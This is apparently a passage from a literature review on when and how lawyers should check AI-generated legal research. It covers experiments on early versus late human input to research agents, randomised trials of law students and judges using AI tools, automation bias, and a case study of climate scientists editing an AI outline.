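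|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 2.07 | 8.82 |
| Research only | 1.56 | 4.20 |
| Writing only | 0.55 | 1.69 |
| All three | 4.68 | 9.74 |

Asking questions during planning helped both models more than asking at any other single stage, even though the agent could ask only once during planning and three times during research. This one exchange produced about 90% of the gain from all three stages for Llama but less than half for Gemini, so later questions still mattered for Gemini.

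However, the design gave planning an advantage. Feng and colleagues had shortened the original requests by 10% to 90% to give the agents something to ask about. One original request was for the power level, techniques and fate of each significant character in the anime series *Saint Seiya*. The shortened version was for an overview of the main classes of armour and their representative characters. A question at the start could recover some of the missing detail. A lawyer who writes a full and careful request might gain much less from such questions.

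The simulated user also knew far more than a lawyer would. It was told to guide the agent towards a report as similar as possible to the target, and Feng and colleagues then measured that similarity. To check for leaks, they had a model classify the answers, and it classed about 98% as statements of preference rather than content for the report. Giving the simulated user only a short summary of the target made little difference. But even a general preference helps the agent when it comes from someone who has seen the target. If the agent asked about a minor point, the simulated user was told to steer it back to the target's main focus.

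When two people answered the questions for ten tasks, the average score rose from 71.25 to 76.76, compared with 78.42 when a simulated user answered. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend entirely on a model giving the answers, though ten tasks are too few to say much more.

A report could score well on this test by matching the target closely and still misstate a source, because the researchers did not assess factual accuracy or citations. The user could also only answer questions, whereas a lawyer at a checkpoint can raise a point that the system did not ask about, such as a recent judgment that changes the law.

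### Asking for changes after the draft

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested input given after writing. They had five deep research agents write reports on 266 questions, then asked for one round of changes. Some requests named a missing point, and others concerned only the format, such as adding a glossary. In a third version, they only asked the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. A language model wrote the specific requests, using lists of points that experts thought a good report should cover.

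The agents nearly always did what was asked, but they also damaged other parts of the report. The table shows how often they fully added the missing point, and how many of the expected points in the first draft they dropped or covered less well. The last column gives the change in the share of cited claims supported by their sources, as a range over three sets of questions.

| Agent | Missing point added | Earlier points lost or weakened, content request | Earlier points lost or weakened, format request | Citation support after content request, in points |
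|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | −10.3 to −16.9 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | −8.5 to −26.7 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | −5.2 to −9.1 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | Not measured |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | −4.0 to −5.8 |

Suppose a draft covers 20 of the expected points and the reader asks for one more. At the average rates, the agent would add the new point about nine times out of ten, but it would drop or weaken about six of the original 20. The overall coverage score fell for four of the five agents, though by at most 11.5 points, which is less than these losses suggest. Some of the losses were partial, and the revisions probably also added a few points that nobody had asked for.

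The paper's summary gives a lower range of 16% to 28% for the content lost. That matches each agent's average over all three kinds of request, including the instruction to reflect, which did less damage to content. But after that instruction, Sonar produced a report with no citations 68% of the time.

Content could be lost even when a reader asked only for a change in style. In one example, a reader asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The revised passage had livelier sentences but was missing its last paragraph. In a legal report, the missing paragraph might describe an exception, and a lawyer who had asked only for shorter sentences would have little reason to look for it.

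By the fourth version of its report, Sonar met only 66% of the requests from all the earlier rounds, down from 90% after the first. The agents lost less of the earlier content when they received several requests at once. A lawyer should therefore probably collect all the comments before asking an AI to revise a draft.

Chen and colleagues also tried two fixes on a smaller set of 75 questions. One turned the request into a detailed list of edits, and the other gave the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. With the separate model, OpenAI's agent lost 10.7% of its earlier points after a content request, down from 29.6%. But its citation support fell by 30.4 points instead of 22.2. A lawyer comparing the topics covered in the two versions would see an improvement and could miss the weaker citations.

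The agents used fairly small or old models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The stronger o3 model still lost 19.1% of its earlier points after a content request, but Chen and colleagues tested it on only ten questions. Current models may well be more careful. The measurements seem sound, because two of the researchers checked 60 of the automatic judgments about coverage and agreed with about 96% of them.

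The results favour input before writing because there is no text yet that a change could damage. A lawyer can add a heading to an outline without changing the other headings, and the system then writes the report once. If the lawyer asks for the same topic after the draft is written, the system may rewrite sections the lawyer has already checked.

Chen and colleagues never gave the same request before the first draft, so their results do not show that early input works. If they had given it earlier, the agent might have ignored it, or covered it and left out something else. Drafts also vary from one run to the next, so a report written from a corrected outline may lack points that a report from the original outline would have included. The lawyer would never see the other version, so they would not notice the loss.

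The experiment also tested only one kind of late input, in which an AI revises the whole report. A lawyer can correct a sentence by hand without affecting any other sentence. LexGenie can generate a single section at a time, which should limit any damage to that section. Software could also mark every change between two drafts, so the lawyer would see a deleted paragraph straight away. The findings are a good reason to be careful with AI rewrites, but not evidence against final review.

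### What early input adds to a later check

A lawyer has to do a final review in any case, so the most useful comparison is between later input alone and input at both stages, early and later. Three of the experiments allow a rough version of this comparison.

| Experiment | Source of the input | Later input only | Early and later input |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Crowd workers | 53% correct results | 56% correct results |
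| Liu and colleagues | Scripted expert advice | 3 of 10 papers acceptable | 7 of 10 papers acceptable |
| Feng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simulated user with the target report | 74.3 | 78.4 |
| Feng and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick | Simulated user with the target report | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated requests | At least 90% of missing points added, 24% to 39% of earlier points lost or weakened | Not tested |

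In each comparison, early and later input together did better than later input alone, though for the crowd workers the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues gave advice at six stages instead of three, and the agents in Feng and colleagues' test could ask for input five times instead of once. None of the experiments kept the total amount of input the same, so the gains could come from the extra input rather than its timing.

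Across the experiments, neither early nor late input was enough on its own. Crowd workers who could only check the actions could not restore the missing currency trade, and those who could only edit the plan could not stop the assistant from choosing the wrong itinerary. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with experiments that were too large to finish and conclusions that went beyond the results. Results across the experiments also show that extra input can do harm, whether before or after the writing.

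The studies differ on how useful it is to intervene at the planning stage. In Feng and colleagues' test, planning was the best single stage for intervening, while He and colleagues found that editing made plans worse on average. The most likely reason is that the people or models giving input differed in what they knew. The simulated user had read the target report, and the scripted advice reflected an expert's view of what could go wrong. The crowd workers had to find the flaws themselves, and most trusted the flawed plans. Early input seems to help when it comes from someone who knows what is missing. In Meituan's test of machine-revised plans, however, a more complete plan did not always lead to a better report.

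The results for late input also conflict. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, late advice was associated with higher scores, while Chen and colleagues found that late requests usually made reports less complete. But "late" meant different things in the two experiments. Liu and colleagues' late advice started at the analysis of the results, before the system had written the paper, and much of it was to claim less. Chen and colleagues asked for additions to a finished report. Removing an unsupported claim may be safer than asking an AI to add a new topic.

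A lawyer's knowledge would fall between that of the crowd workers and that of the simulated user. A lawyer new to the field would be closer to the crowd workers, but would probably read more carefully, having more at stake than a five-pence bonus.

The simulated user's job was to make the report match a known target, so even a specialist should not copy it. A lawyer who steers the research towards an expected answer may get a report that confirms it and leaves out a judgment that would have changed the advice. Under Feng and colleagues' scoring, the closer match would be an improvement, but it could be a serious error for the client. At an early checkpoint, adding issues and sources is probably safer than narrowing the research to fit a conclusion.

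Late AI revisions also create more work for someone who is answerable for the text. A crowd worker could accept the result and move on, but a lawyer who asks an AI to add a paragraph the evening before a filing can no longer rely on earlier checks. Unless the software shows exactly what changed, the lawyer has to reread the whole report and recheck its citations.

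## Randomised trials of lawyers and law students working with AI

Most of the input in the timing experiments came from scripts, language models or crowd workers. The randomised trials in law involve law students or judges doing legal work, so their results carry over more easily to legal research. None of them let participants edit passages or an outline before the AI wrote, so none measures a checkpoint directly. In some trials participants saw a finished answer or draft, and in others they saw evidence, such as highlighted words or quotations from a case file. A lawyer at a passage checkpoint has only the evidence, so it matters whether seeing evidence helps people check AI work.

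### Recommendations with quotations attached

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had developed with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Only 6% of defendants in this court's debt collection cases respond, so there is usually no opposing party to point out mistakes in the paperwork. Court staff review up to 30,000 requests a year, spending about four minutes on each.

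The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. In 4%, they found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim brought too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

The tool, called the Default Assistant, checks seven legal requirements. For each part of a requirement, it searches the case file, which averages 55 pages, and retrieves either four or ten pages. GPT-4.1 picks out the relevant quotations and tables, and ordinary software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find. GPT-4.1 then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes a short explanation. The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotations together, and can open the original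 page. The software checks the quotations between retrieval and writing, which is also when a lawyer would step in at a passage checkpoint.

In the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then worked either with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Everyone had the full case files, a checklist of the requirements and ten minutes per case. Any requirement they hadn't reached by then counted as satisfied. The majority view of three trained research assistants was used as the correct answer. The students were supposed to review 12 cases each, for a total of 792 reviews, but the results cover only 204 reviews from each group, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

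Average accuracy rose from 88% without the assistant to 94% with it, and the time per requirement fell by 26%, from about 49 seconds to 37.

| Requirement | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim brought in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
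| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the first three requirements, which all involve searching many pages for a particular fact.

These averages don't show what kinds of mistakes the students made. Each group made 1,428 decisions (204 reviews, each covering seven requirements). The counts below are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall rates.

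| Type of error | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a defect (out of 89) | 22 | 14 |
| Rejected a requirement that the case met | 145 | 77 |
| Total | 167 | 91 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. A likely reason is that a student who can't find an address in 55 pages may conclude that it isn't there, and the tool can correct this by quoting the address. Showing that something is missing is much harder for a tool. Most of the small gain in defects found came from one requirement, that the company must not request more than it claimed in its complaint. Students with the assistant found 17 of those 18 defects, while students without the assistant found 11. Checking this requirement mainly means comparing figures, and the tool can quote both.

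The trial has no group that saw the recommendations without the quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed. The checklist may also have helped both groups, since even students without the assistant, who were new to the work, rejected more defective cases than the court had. Legal research rarely comes with such a checklist. Among the report systems, LEXI is the closest match, because its lawyers also check answers to set questions against a closed set of documents.

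### Highlights against summaries

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with separate groups for evidence and finished text. In the trial, 206 students from nine US law schools read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Some students also saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some saw AI highlighting in the text, some saw both and some saw neither. The model that wrote the summaries also produced the highlighting, with darker shading on words that had more influence on the summary.

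Students without AI took just over 22 minutes on average. Those with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes, about 30% less. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both were slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for that difference is weak. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

The questions were about details, such as the state in which a company had its address for service. A one-sentence summary can't contain many details, so students with a summary still had to search the complaint. Highlighting helps with that search, and it didn't seem to make students neglect the rest of the text. In a parallel study with the same participants, Nielsen and co-workers found that students divided their time between the parts of a complaint in the same proportions with or without highlighting. This is mildly reassuring for passage checkpoints, where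 a lawyer might read a highlighted sentence and skip the qualification two lines below.

However, the trial used only good AI output. Two attorneys had rated each summary fit to publish, a standard that 58 of 100 randomly selected summaries met. The trial therefore doesn't show whether students would have noticed a wrong summary or misleading highlights. Nielsen and colleagues collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and their one-sentence summaries differ greatly from a modern AI report. Their test for equal accuracy could rule out only differences of more than about six or seven percentage points.

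Lawyers may not choose the kind of help that works best. In interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), four legal experts preferred AI summaries to a tool that emphasises the important words in the original text.

### Help with whole documents

Early trials mostly tested whether a chatbot's finished answers improved students' work. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), GPT-4 raised students' law exam scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) then had 59 students complete four realistic drafting tasks. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where it helped, the least skilled students gained the most. Both trials used a model that is now outdated.

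Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues compared two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 working paper. The tools were o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses RAG. Each of 127 law students completed six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI, and the researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

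The table's results come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), except for the count of invented material in work done without AI, which comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime*. vLex makes Vincent AI, but it quotes the count from the working paper.

| Help | Gain in quality | Time saved | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 |
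| Vincent AI | 8–15% | 14–37% | 3 |
| o1-preview | 10–28% | 12–28% | 11 |

The gains in quality came from four of the six tasks, and the time savings from five. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when they analysed a single complaint that the researchers had supplied. This fits the component tests, in which models did much better when given the right source.

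Students' work contained fewer hallucinations with Vincent AI, which works from retrieved sources, than with o1-preview, but the counts are small. Each row covers about 250 pieces of work. If students had the same underlying hallucination rate with o1-preview as without AI, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12% of the time. Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts and ran on a different model, so the retrieved sources may not explain the whole difference between the tools.

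The difference between reasoning models and retrieval tools has also narrowed, because general chatbots now search for sources. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) cites a July 2025 test in which ChatGPT with web search scored 80% for accuracy and three legal AI tools scored 78% to 81%. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. The newer models still hallucinated, often more than the older ones.

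### AI at the start and at the end

A Minnesota trial from 2026 gave some students AI from the beginning and others AI only for the last step. About 100 upper-year law students worked on a problem in property law that was new to them. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the four tasks:

1. Students had 75 minutes to write a memo on the legal rule, using only five supplied sources. One group also used Gemini 2.5 Pro.
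2. Both groups took a ten-minute quiz without AI, the sources or their memos.
3. Both groups had 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's case without AI, but they could consult their first memo.
4. Both groups had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students who used AI for the first memo did 50% to 70% better on it and finished sooner. They also wrote better second memos, although nobody had AI for those. The university sees this as a sign that early AI use strengthened the students' own reasoning. But the AI group also had better first memos to consult, which alone may explain the result. Early AI use did no measurable harm on the quiz, when nobody could see a memo.

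If the better first memo is the explanation, the trial supports one part of the case for checkpoints, that a better intermediate document leads to a better final one. However, the AI helped with the intermediate document and a person wrote the final text, which is the reverse of their roles at a checkpoint. The students also had all five sources from the start, so the trial doesn't test how well anyone finds a missing one.

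The last step helped many students with weak drafts, but some strong drafts got worse. In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz suggested that fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI might explain this. Chance may also play a part, because a memo that gets an unusually high grade partly through luck will tend to get a lower one when someone grades a new version, and no group revised without AI for comparison. Still, Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they asked AI agents to revise whole reports. A lawyer who has already written a good analysis may have more to lose from a late AI rewrite than from AI help with the sources.

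### How often people catch the AI's mistakes

The clearest way to test reviewers is to plant known errors and count how many they find. None of these legal trials did that, but the Default Assistant made its own errors, which allow a rough version of the test.

The assistant alone was right on about 93% of the requirements. Students who used it were right on 94%, so their checking added about one point, which was not a statistically significant difference. On whether the request matched the complaint, the assistant alone scored 93% and the students using it scored 91%.

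Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but the gain was only one point because the students added almost as many errors as they removed. The assistant's accuracy implies about 100 wrong recommendations across the 1,428 decisions. If the students corrected more than half of them, fewer than 50 remained. But the students made 91 errors in total, so around 40 or more must have come from rejecting correct recommendations or running out of time. The share of AI errors caught therefore doesn't show how often students accepted correct recommendations, which appropriate reliance also requires.

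*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest trial, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges trained to use JudgeGPT, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

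That is encouraging, but appeals are a rough measure of legal errors. Someone who loses a case may be unable to afford an appeal, or may not know that the judge overlooked a precedent. The training seems to have worked partly by changing how judges used the AI. They used it more to improve and summarise text, and less to answer open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to check. The measured outcomes don't show whether the training also made judges better at spotting wrong answers.

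*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) combines a survey of 380 Indian law students with a test of how often models give a wrong verdict while rating their certainty at 9 or 10 out of 10. The test is useful because a confident tone can mislead a reader, but a survey of attitudes doesn't measure how many wrong verdicts a student would reject. LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* describes a University of Wollongong study that found "verification drift", in which people start out cautious but come to trust polished AI answers. A four-hour trial like the one on default judgments might be too short to detect this change. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

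### Warnings, rewards and first judgments

Evidence from direct tests of ways to reduce automation bias has to come from outside law. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes several such tests.

Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students checked its summaries more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked its maths. Some said they already trusted AI with maths, and some blamed the time limit. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" at the top of a legal report would probably prompt less checking than a specific one, such as a note that a cited case has a negative history.

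Researchers at the Wharton School gave people feedback after each item and paid them for correct answers. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI but didn't eliminate it. Lawyers already have strong reasons to be right, including the risk of court sanctions, but they rarely get feedback so quickly. They may not learn that a report missed a case until the other side cites it, if they learn at all.

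Another common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In a simulation of drone warfare, participants first classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants, and most of their answers were right. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases. Committing to an answer first wasn't enough to protect them from bad advice, though it may still have helped, because the study had no comparison group that saw the robot's view first. The Minnesota trial suggests a similar problem in law. The students wrote a full analysis of their own, and some then accepted revisions that made it worse.

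A lawyer's first judgment might work better at an outline checkpoint if the lawyer writes it down before seeing the AI's outline. The lawyer could list the issues and leading cases they expect, and software could show how the list and the outline differ. The lawyer could still drop a correct heading because the AI left it out, but would have to do so knowingly.

The legal trials don't settle whether expertise helps. They measured students' skill by the quality of their work, not by how many AI errors they found, and none compared experienced lawyers with newcomers. In the GPT-4 drafting trial the weakest students gained the most, and in the Minnesota trial strong drafts were at greatest risk. Both results concern the quality of a document after AI help, so they don't show that specialists are worse at judging a list of cases. The studies of legal search give some reason to expect specialists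 to be better at it.

### Treating the lawyer's check as a stage

Developers measure the recall of their search and the faithfulness of their citations, but they usually assume that the lawyer's check works. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, found that the means of checking results are often missing. It examined 24 systems that can carry out at least part of a research project. Developers had released the code for 83% of these systems, but had released the settings or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

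Ding and colleagues also recorded where a person could step in, as one of seven features that help an outsider audit a system. For a legal report, such a record might show that a lawyer deleted four passages and approved the rest at 3:10 pm. Like the signatures that Williams criticises, the record wouldn't show how good the review was. The lawyer's check has an error rate, as the search does, and a developer can estimate that rate only by comparing the lawyer's decisions with known correct answers.

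Without the figure for the assistant alone, a court could easily have credited human review for the accuracy in the default judgment trial. The same amount of checking might contribute much more on a task where the AI was less accurate, so developers would need to measure the effect of checking separately for each kind of work.

### Whether people read the evidence

The trials give some support for showing lawyers source passages instead of finished prose. Highlighting saved time but summaries didn't, and quotations accompanied gains in speed and accuracy. Worledge and colleagues also cite experiments from outside law in which explanations of an AI's reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while evidence that let them check an answer could make them less likely to do so.

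A citation can reassure people who never open it, and a busy lawyer may take a row of links as a sign that someone has checked the work. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting cut the time two legally trained reviewers needed to check an AI summary from 148 seconds to 83. The reviewers also said that highlighting made them trust the summaries more. Because the study had only two reviewers and no numerical score for quality, it can't show whether they became more efficient or just less careful.

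In the default judgment trial, at least, the students were more accurate as well as faster, so they weren't simply checking less. Their confidence rose by only about two points out of 100, which could be chance. The researchers recorded decisions, time and confidence, but don't report how often students opened the original pages. The students may not have needed to, since the quotations appeared right below each recommendation. A lawyer reading a report with footnotes has to leave the text to see the evidence, so is probably less likely to check it.

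A lawyer who reads every quotation still sees only what the AI selected. Students with the assistant found 12 of the 19 defects in debtors' addresses, one fewer than students without it. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but nothing suggests that the quotations helped students find these omissions, even though the students had the full files.

A passage checkpoint avoids part of the problem with unopened citations, because no paragraph has been written yet and the lawyer's task is to read the passages. The lawyer can still skim the list and approve it. The students in both evidence trials had specific questions to answer, which gave them a reason to look closely. A checkpoint with questions such as "Which passage sets the time limit?" would resemble those trials more closely than a list of passages above an "approve" button.

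## Observation and interviews: what experts do with drafts and outlines

In a 2026 case study, a team of 13 wrote a report with an AI assistant, and eight climate scientists edited an outline before the AI wrote from it. None of the students or judges in the randomised trials did this. Case studies, interviews and surveys can show how long people spend at each stage, what they change and what they would like to control, but not whether editing makes the report more accurate, because nobody wrote a version without the edits for comparison.

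### Climate scientists edit an outline

Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, describe how the team assessed the risk that a group of Atlantic currents might collapse. The currents, known as the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), carry heat northwards. Experts disagree about how much they have weakened and how close they are to collapse. As in a report on an unsettled legal question, the writers had to weigh conflicting sources and could not run an experiment to find the answer. An assistant built on Google's Gemini models worked with them for five weeks in late 2025, in three phases:

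1. The assistant proposed an outline, and eight of the scientists edited it.
2. The assistant expanded the edited outline into a full draft. It then searched a collection of about 1,660 papers for sources to support each section and added citations. The scientists revised the sections in groups.
3. The assistant merged the sections and their references, and four scientists made a final pass.

| Phase | Length before editing | Length after editing | Versions | Time |
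|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 798 words | 2,107 words | 16 | 5 h 17 min |
| Sections | 3,475 words | 8,269 words | 78 | 33 h 48 min |
| Full report | 7,787 words | 7,918 words | 10 | 7 h 28 min |

The outline took 11% of the 46 hours 33 minutes logged in the software. That total excludes any reading the scientists did elsewhere.

The scientists changed the outline in ways a lawyer might. They added a heading on the strength of the evidence to each of the four main sections, separated the effects of a gradual weakening of the currents from those of a sudden collapse, and moved the material on prevention and adaptation into the section on impacts. They also added recent models in which the currents look more stable.

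Most, but not all, of these changes reached the draft. The assistant included the new evidence heading in only three of the four sections. It also left out the scientists' point that a collapse could set off other abrupt changes, such as the loss of the Amazon rainforest. Software could easily check that every approved heading appears in the draft, but checking every point under the headings would be harder.

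### How much survived and how much was new

Buck and colleagues measured the editing by matching sentences in the AI's first version with sentences in the final one. Two sentences match if they express the same theme or concept. Retention is the share of the AI's sentences that have a match in the final version:

retention = matched AI sentences ÷ all AI sentences

Intervention is the share of final sentences that have no match in the AI's version:

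intervention = 1 − (matched final sentences ÷ all final sentences)

Suppose an AI drafts 10 sentences. An editor deletes one, merges two others into one, leaves the other seven unchanged and writes 12 new ones. Nine of the 10 original sentences survive in some form, so retention is 90%. The final text has 20 sentences, and eight of them match the draft, so intervention is 1 − 8/20, or 60%.

| | AI sentences | With a match | Final sentences | With a match | Retention | Intervention |
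|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 82 | 81 | 121 | 76 | 98.8% | 37.2% |
| Report | 131 | 123 | 288 | 120 | 93.9% | 58.3% |

The scientists mostly added material and rarely deleted any. They completely removed only one sentence of the AI's outline and eight of its draft report, while 168 sentences of the final report were new. This fits the evidence from component tests that missing material matters more than surplus. But people may also keep text because it is already there. In a survey after the study, four of the 13 scientists agreed that the AI's draft had narrowed their thinking, three disagreed and six were neutral.

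The measures can overstate or understate human work. Buck and colleagues describe intervention as new human work, but the assistant generated about 80% of the revisions, usually on a scientist's instructions. Some of the "new" sentences are therefore in the AI's words, and a few may contain its ideas. The measures also don't count detail that someone adds to an existing sentence. The average outline entry grew from about 10 words to 17, so the intervention score of 37% understates how much the scientists changed the outline.

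The scientists still had to revise the text heavily after editing the outline. They spent another 41 hours on it, more than doubled its length, and raised the number of references from 26 to 79 before cutting it to 67. Ten of the 13 said they had to rewrite an AI section completely at least occasionally. Only three named outlining among the tasks where the AI saved them most time, compared with eight for drafting and summarising. No comparison group skipped the outline edit, so it is unknown whether the later work would have been even heavier without it.

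### An error that got through the outline edit

One entry in the conclusion of the AI's outline began "Consensus on ongoing AMOC weakening" and then noted deep uncertainty about how close these Atlantic currents were to a tipping point. The scientists changed the second half to "deep uncertainty and low confidence" but kept the claim of consensus, although elsewhere their outline gave only medium confidence that the currents had weakened.

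The assistant then turned the entry into a stronger claim, writing in its draft that scientists had reached a consensus that the AMOC is weakening and that human activity is a significant cause. It cited a single review article in support. The scientists corrected the claim only when they worked on the text. The final version says that several lines of evidence suggest the currents "may have weakened".

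The sentence still counts as retained because both versions are about the same subject. An expert editing a legal report could likewise change "the claim is in time" to "the claim is out of time" without lowering the report's retention score. High retention therefore doesn't mean the AI's draft was mostly right.

The assistant wrote the text first and then looked for sources to support it, which may have contributed to the error. A system that retrieves passages before writing should be less prone to this, but a conclusion in the outline could still steer its search. One of the scientists objected to stating key findings before the group had assessed the evidence. For the same reason, a lawyer editing an outline should probably prefer a heading such as "Is the claim in time?" to "The claim is out of time".

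The scientists also had no checkpoint for reviewing sources before the draft. They later added measurements of ocean heat and salinity that the assistant had missed and that suggested a more stable circulation. If they had reviewed the sources first, they might have added this evidence before the assistant wrote anything. During editing, they had firm control over citations because the assistant could cite only documents on a list they could add to.

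When someone pressed the assistant to take account of a study with conflicting results, it sometimes gave that study far more space than the other evidence justified. A lawyer who adds one adverse judgment should check that the report doesn't treat it as the leading authority. Early versions of the tool also made unrelated changes when asked for a revision, much like the research agents that Chen and colleagues tested.

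The study provides limited evidence about checkpoints. Buck and colleagues had no control group and studied one team working on one topic. They also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview between the first two phases, which could partly explain the difference between the outline's scores and the report's. The scientists are among the paper's authors, and several of the other authors work at Google DeepMind. The participants estimated that the work would normally take 100 to 200 hours, and the study relies on that estimate.

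When they judged the report's quality, eight called it a solid foundation needing minor polish, three were neutral and two thought it needed a major overhaul. No outside expert checked it for errors. The same records would be much more useful for judging the value of the outline edit if the team published a count of errors in the draft and the final report, and noted the earliest stage at which someone could have caught each one.

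### What legal professionals want to control

Nobody has published a similar record of lawyers working on an AI outline, but *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* reports what legal professionals say they want. Three Harvard researchers interviewed 22 of them, including in-house counsel, practising lawyers and academics, with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. The researchers demonstrated three experimental tools and asked how these might fit into legal work. The demonstrations used academic papers on computing, so the interviewees had to imagine how the tools would handle a contract or a judgment.

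Many interviewees wanted to do the final writing and review themselves. Others wanted to keep control of strategy, clients' priorities and the decision about what to tell the other side. One would not rely on an AI to read judicial opinions, because a summary can obscure a possible argument. A few set no fixed limits on AI use as long as a person supervised the work. Most of these boundaries concern the end of the process, which suggests that interviewees think of final review more readily than of a checkpoint before the text is written.

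The interviewees did care about sources. One said they would trust AI answers more if they could supply and control the database behind them. Another directed the AI to passages they had already picked out, to avoid losing detail in a summary of the whole document. This is close to a passage checkpoint, except that the lawyer makes the first selection.

One of the tools keeps a document's full text on screen and fades the less important words. Ten interviewees preferred the fading to AI summaries, mainly because they could still see the original, while four preferred the summaries. One of the ten said of summaries, "I don't know what got left out." Some interviewees distrusted the fading too, since a reader who overlooks a faded "must" or "may" can misread the clause. The tool also solves the problem of omissions only within a document.

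Many of the experts already use outlines when they write. Several began with notes, a mind map or a rough list of headings, and more than half adapted templates or earlier documents. Two warned that a template can stop the writer from noticing an omission. An AI outline could have the same effect, particularly if it looks complete, which gives lawyers another reason to list the issues they expect before they open it.

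Interviewees' desire for control conflicts with their desire for speed. They wanted tools that were quick to learn and needed few clicks, and one complained that a writing tool involved "a lot of steps". They might welcome a checkpoint in principle but skip it before a deadline, especially if they had to approve several hundred passages. The researchers didn't ask about editing retrieved passages or an AI outline, so the interviews don't show how many would use such a feature.

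### When ten results are really one

*What the Scores Miss* (2026) presents an early version of a drafting tool for UK judges, based on one of the tools from the interviews. The tool never writes text of its own. When the judge presses the tab key, it searches about 4,000 judgments for sentences similar to the last 100 characters of the draft and shows a ranked list, much like the list at a passage checkpoint.

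The researchers tested four ways of labelling the sentences before the search. For each way, they ran eight test texts, took ten suggestions for each text, and graded whether each suggestion offered a genuine legal analogy. An expert in Irish and UK law reviewed and corrected the grades. The suggestions with the highest similarity scores, 0.85 and above, often repeated the judge's sentence almost word for word.

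In law, such repeats can mislead. Many judgments quote the same passage from a landmark case, so a list of ten near-identical sentences may look like ten courts reaching the same view independently. A lawyer at a checkpoint could keep all ten and think the point was well supported. LexGenie's search method reduces this repetition but also hides how often courts have relied on the passage. The judicial drafting paper recommends flagging near-verbatim matches instead. Software could show the original once and note that nine later judgments quote it.

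The comparison between the four versions is weaker evidence against similarity scores than the results for individual suggestions, though those results come from a small test. The expert preferred the version with the second-highest average score (0.654) to the one with the highest (0.669), but otherwise ranked the versions in the same order as their scores.

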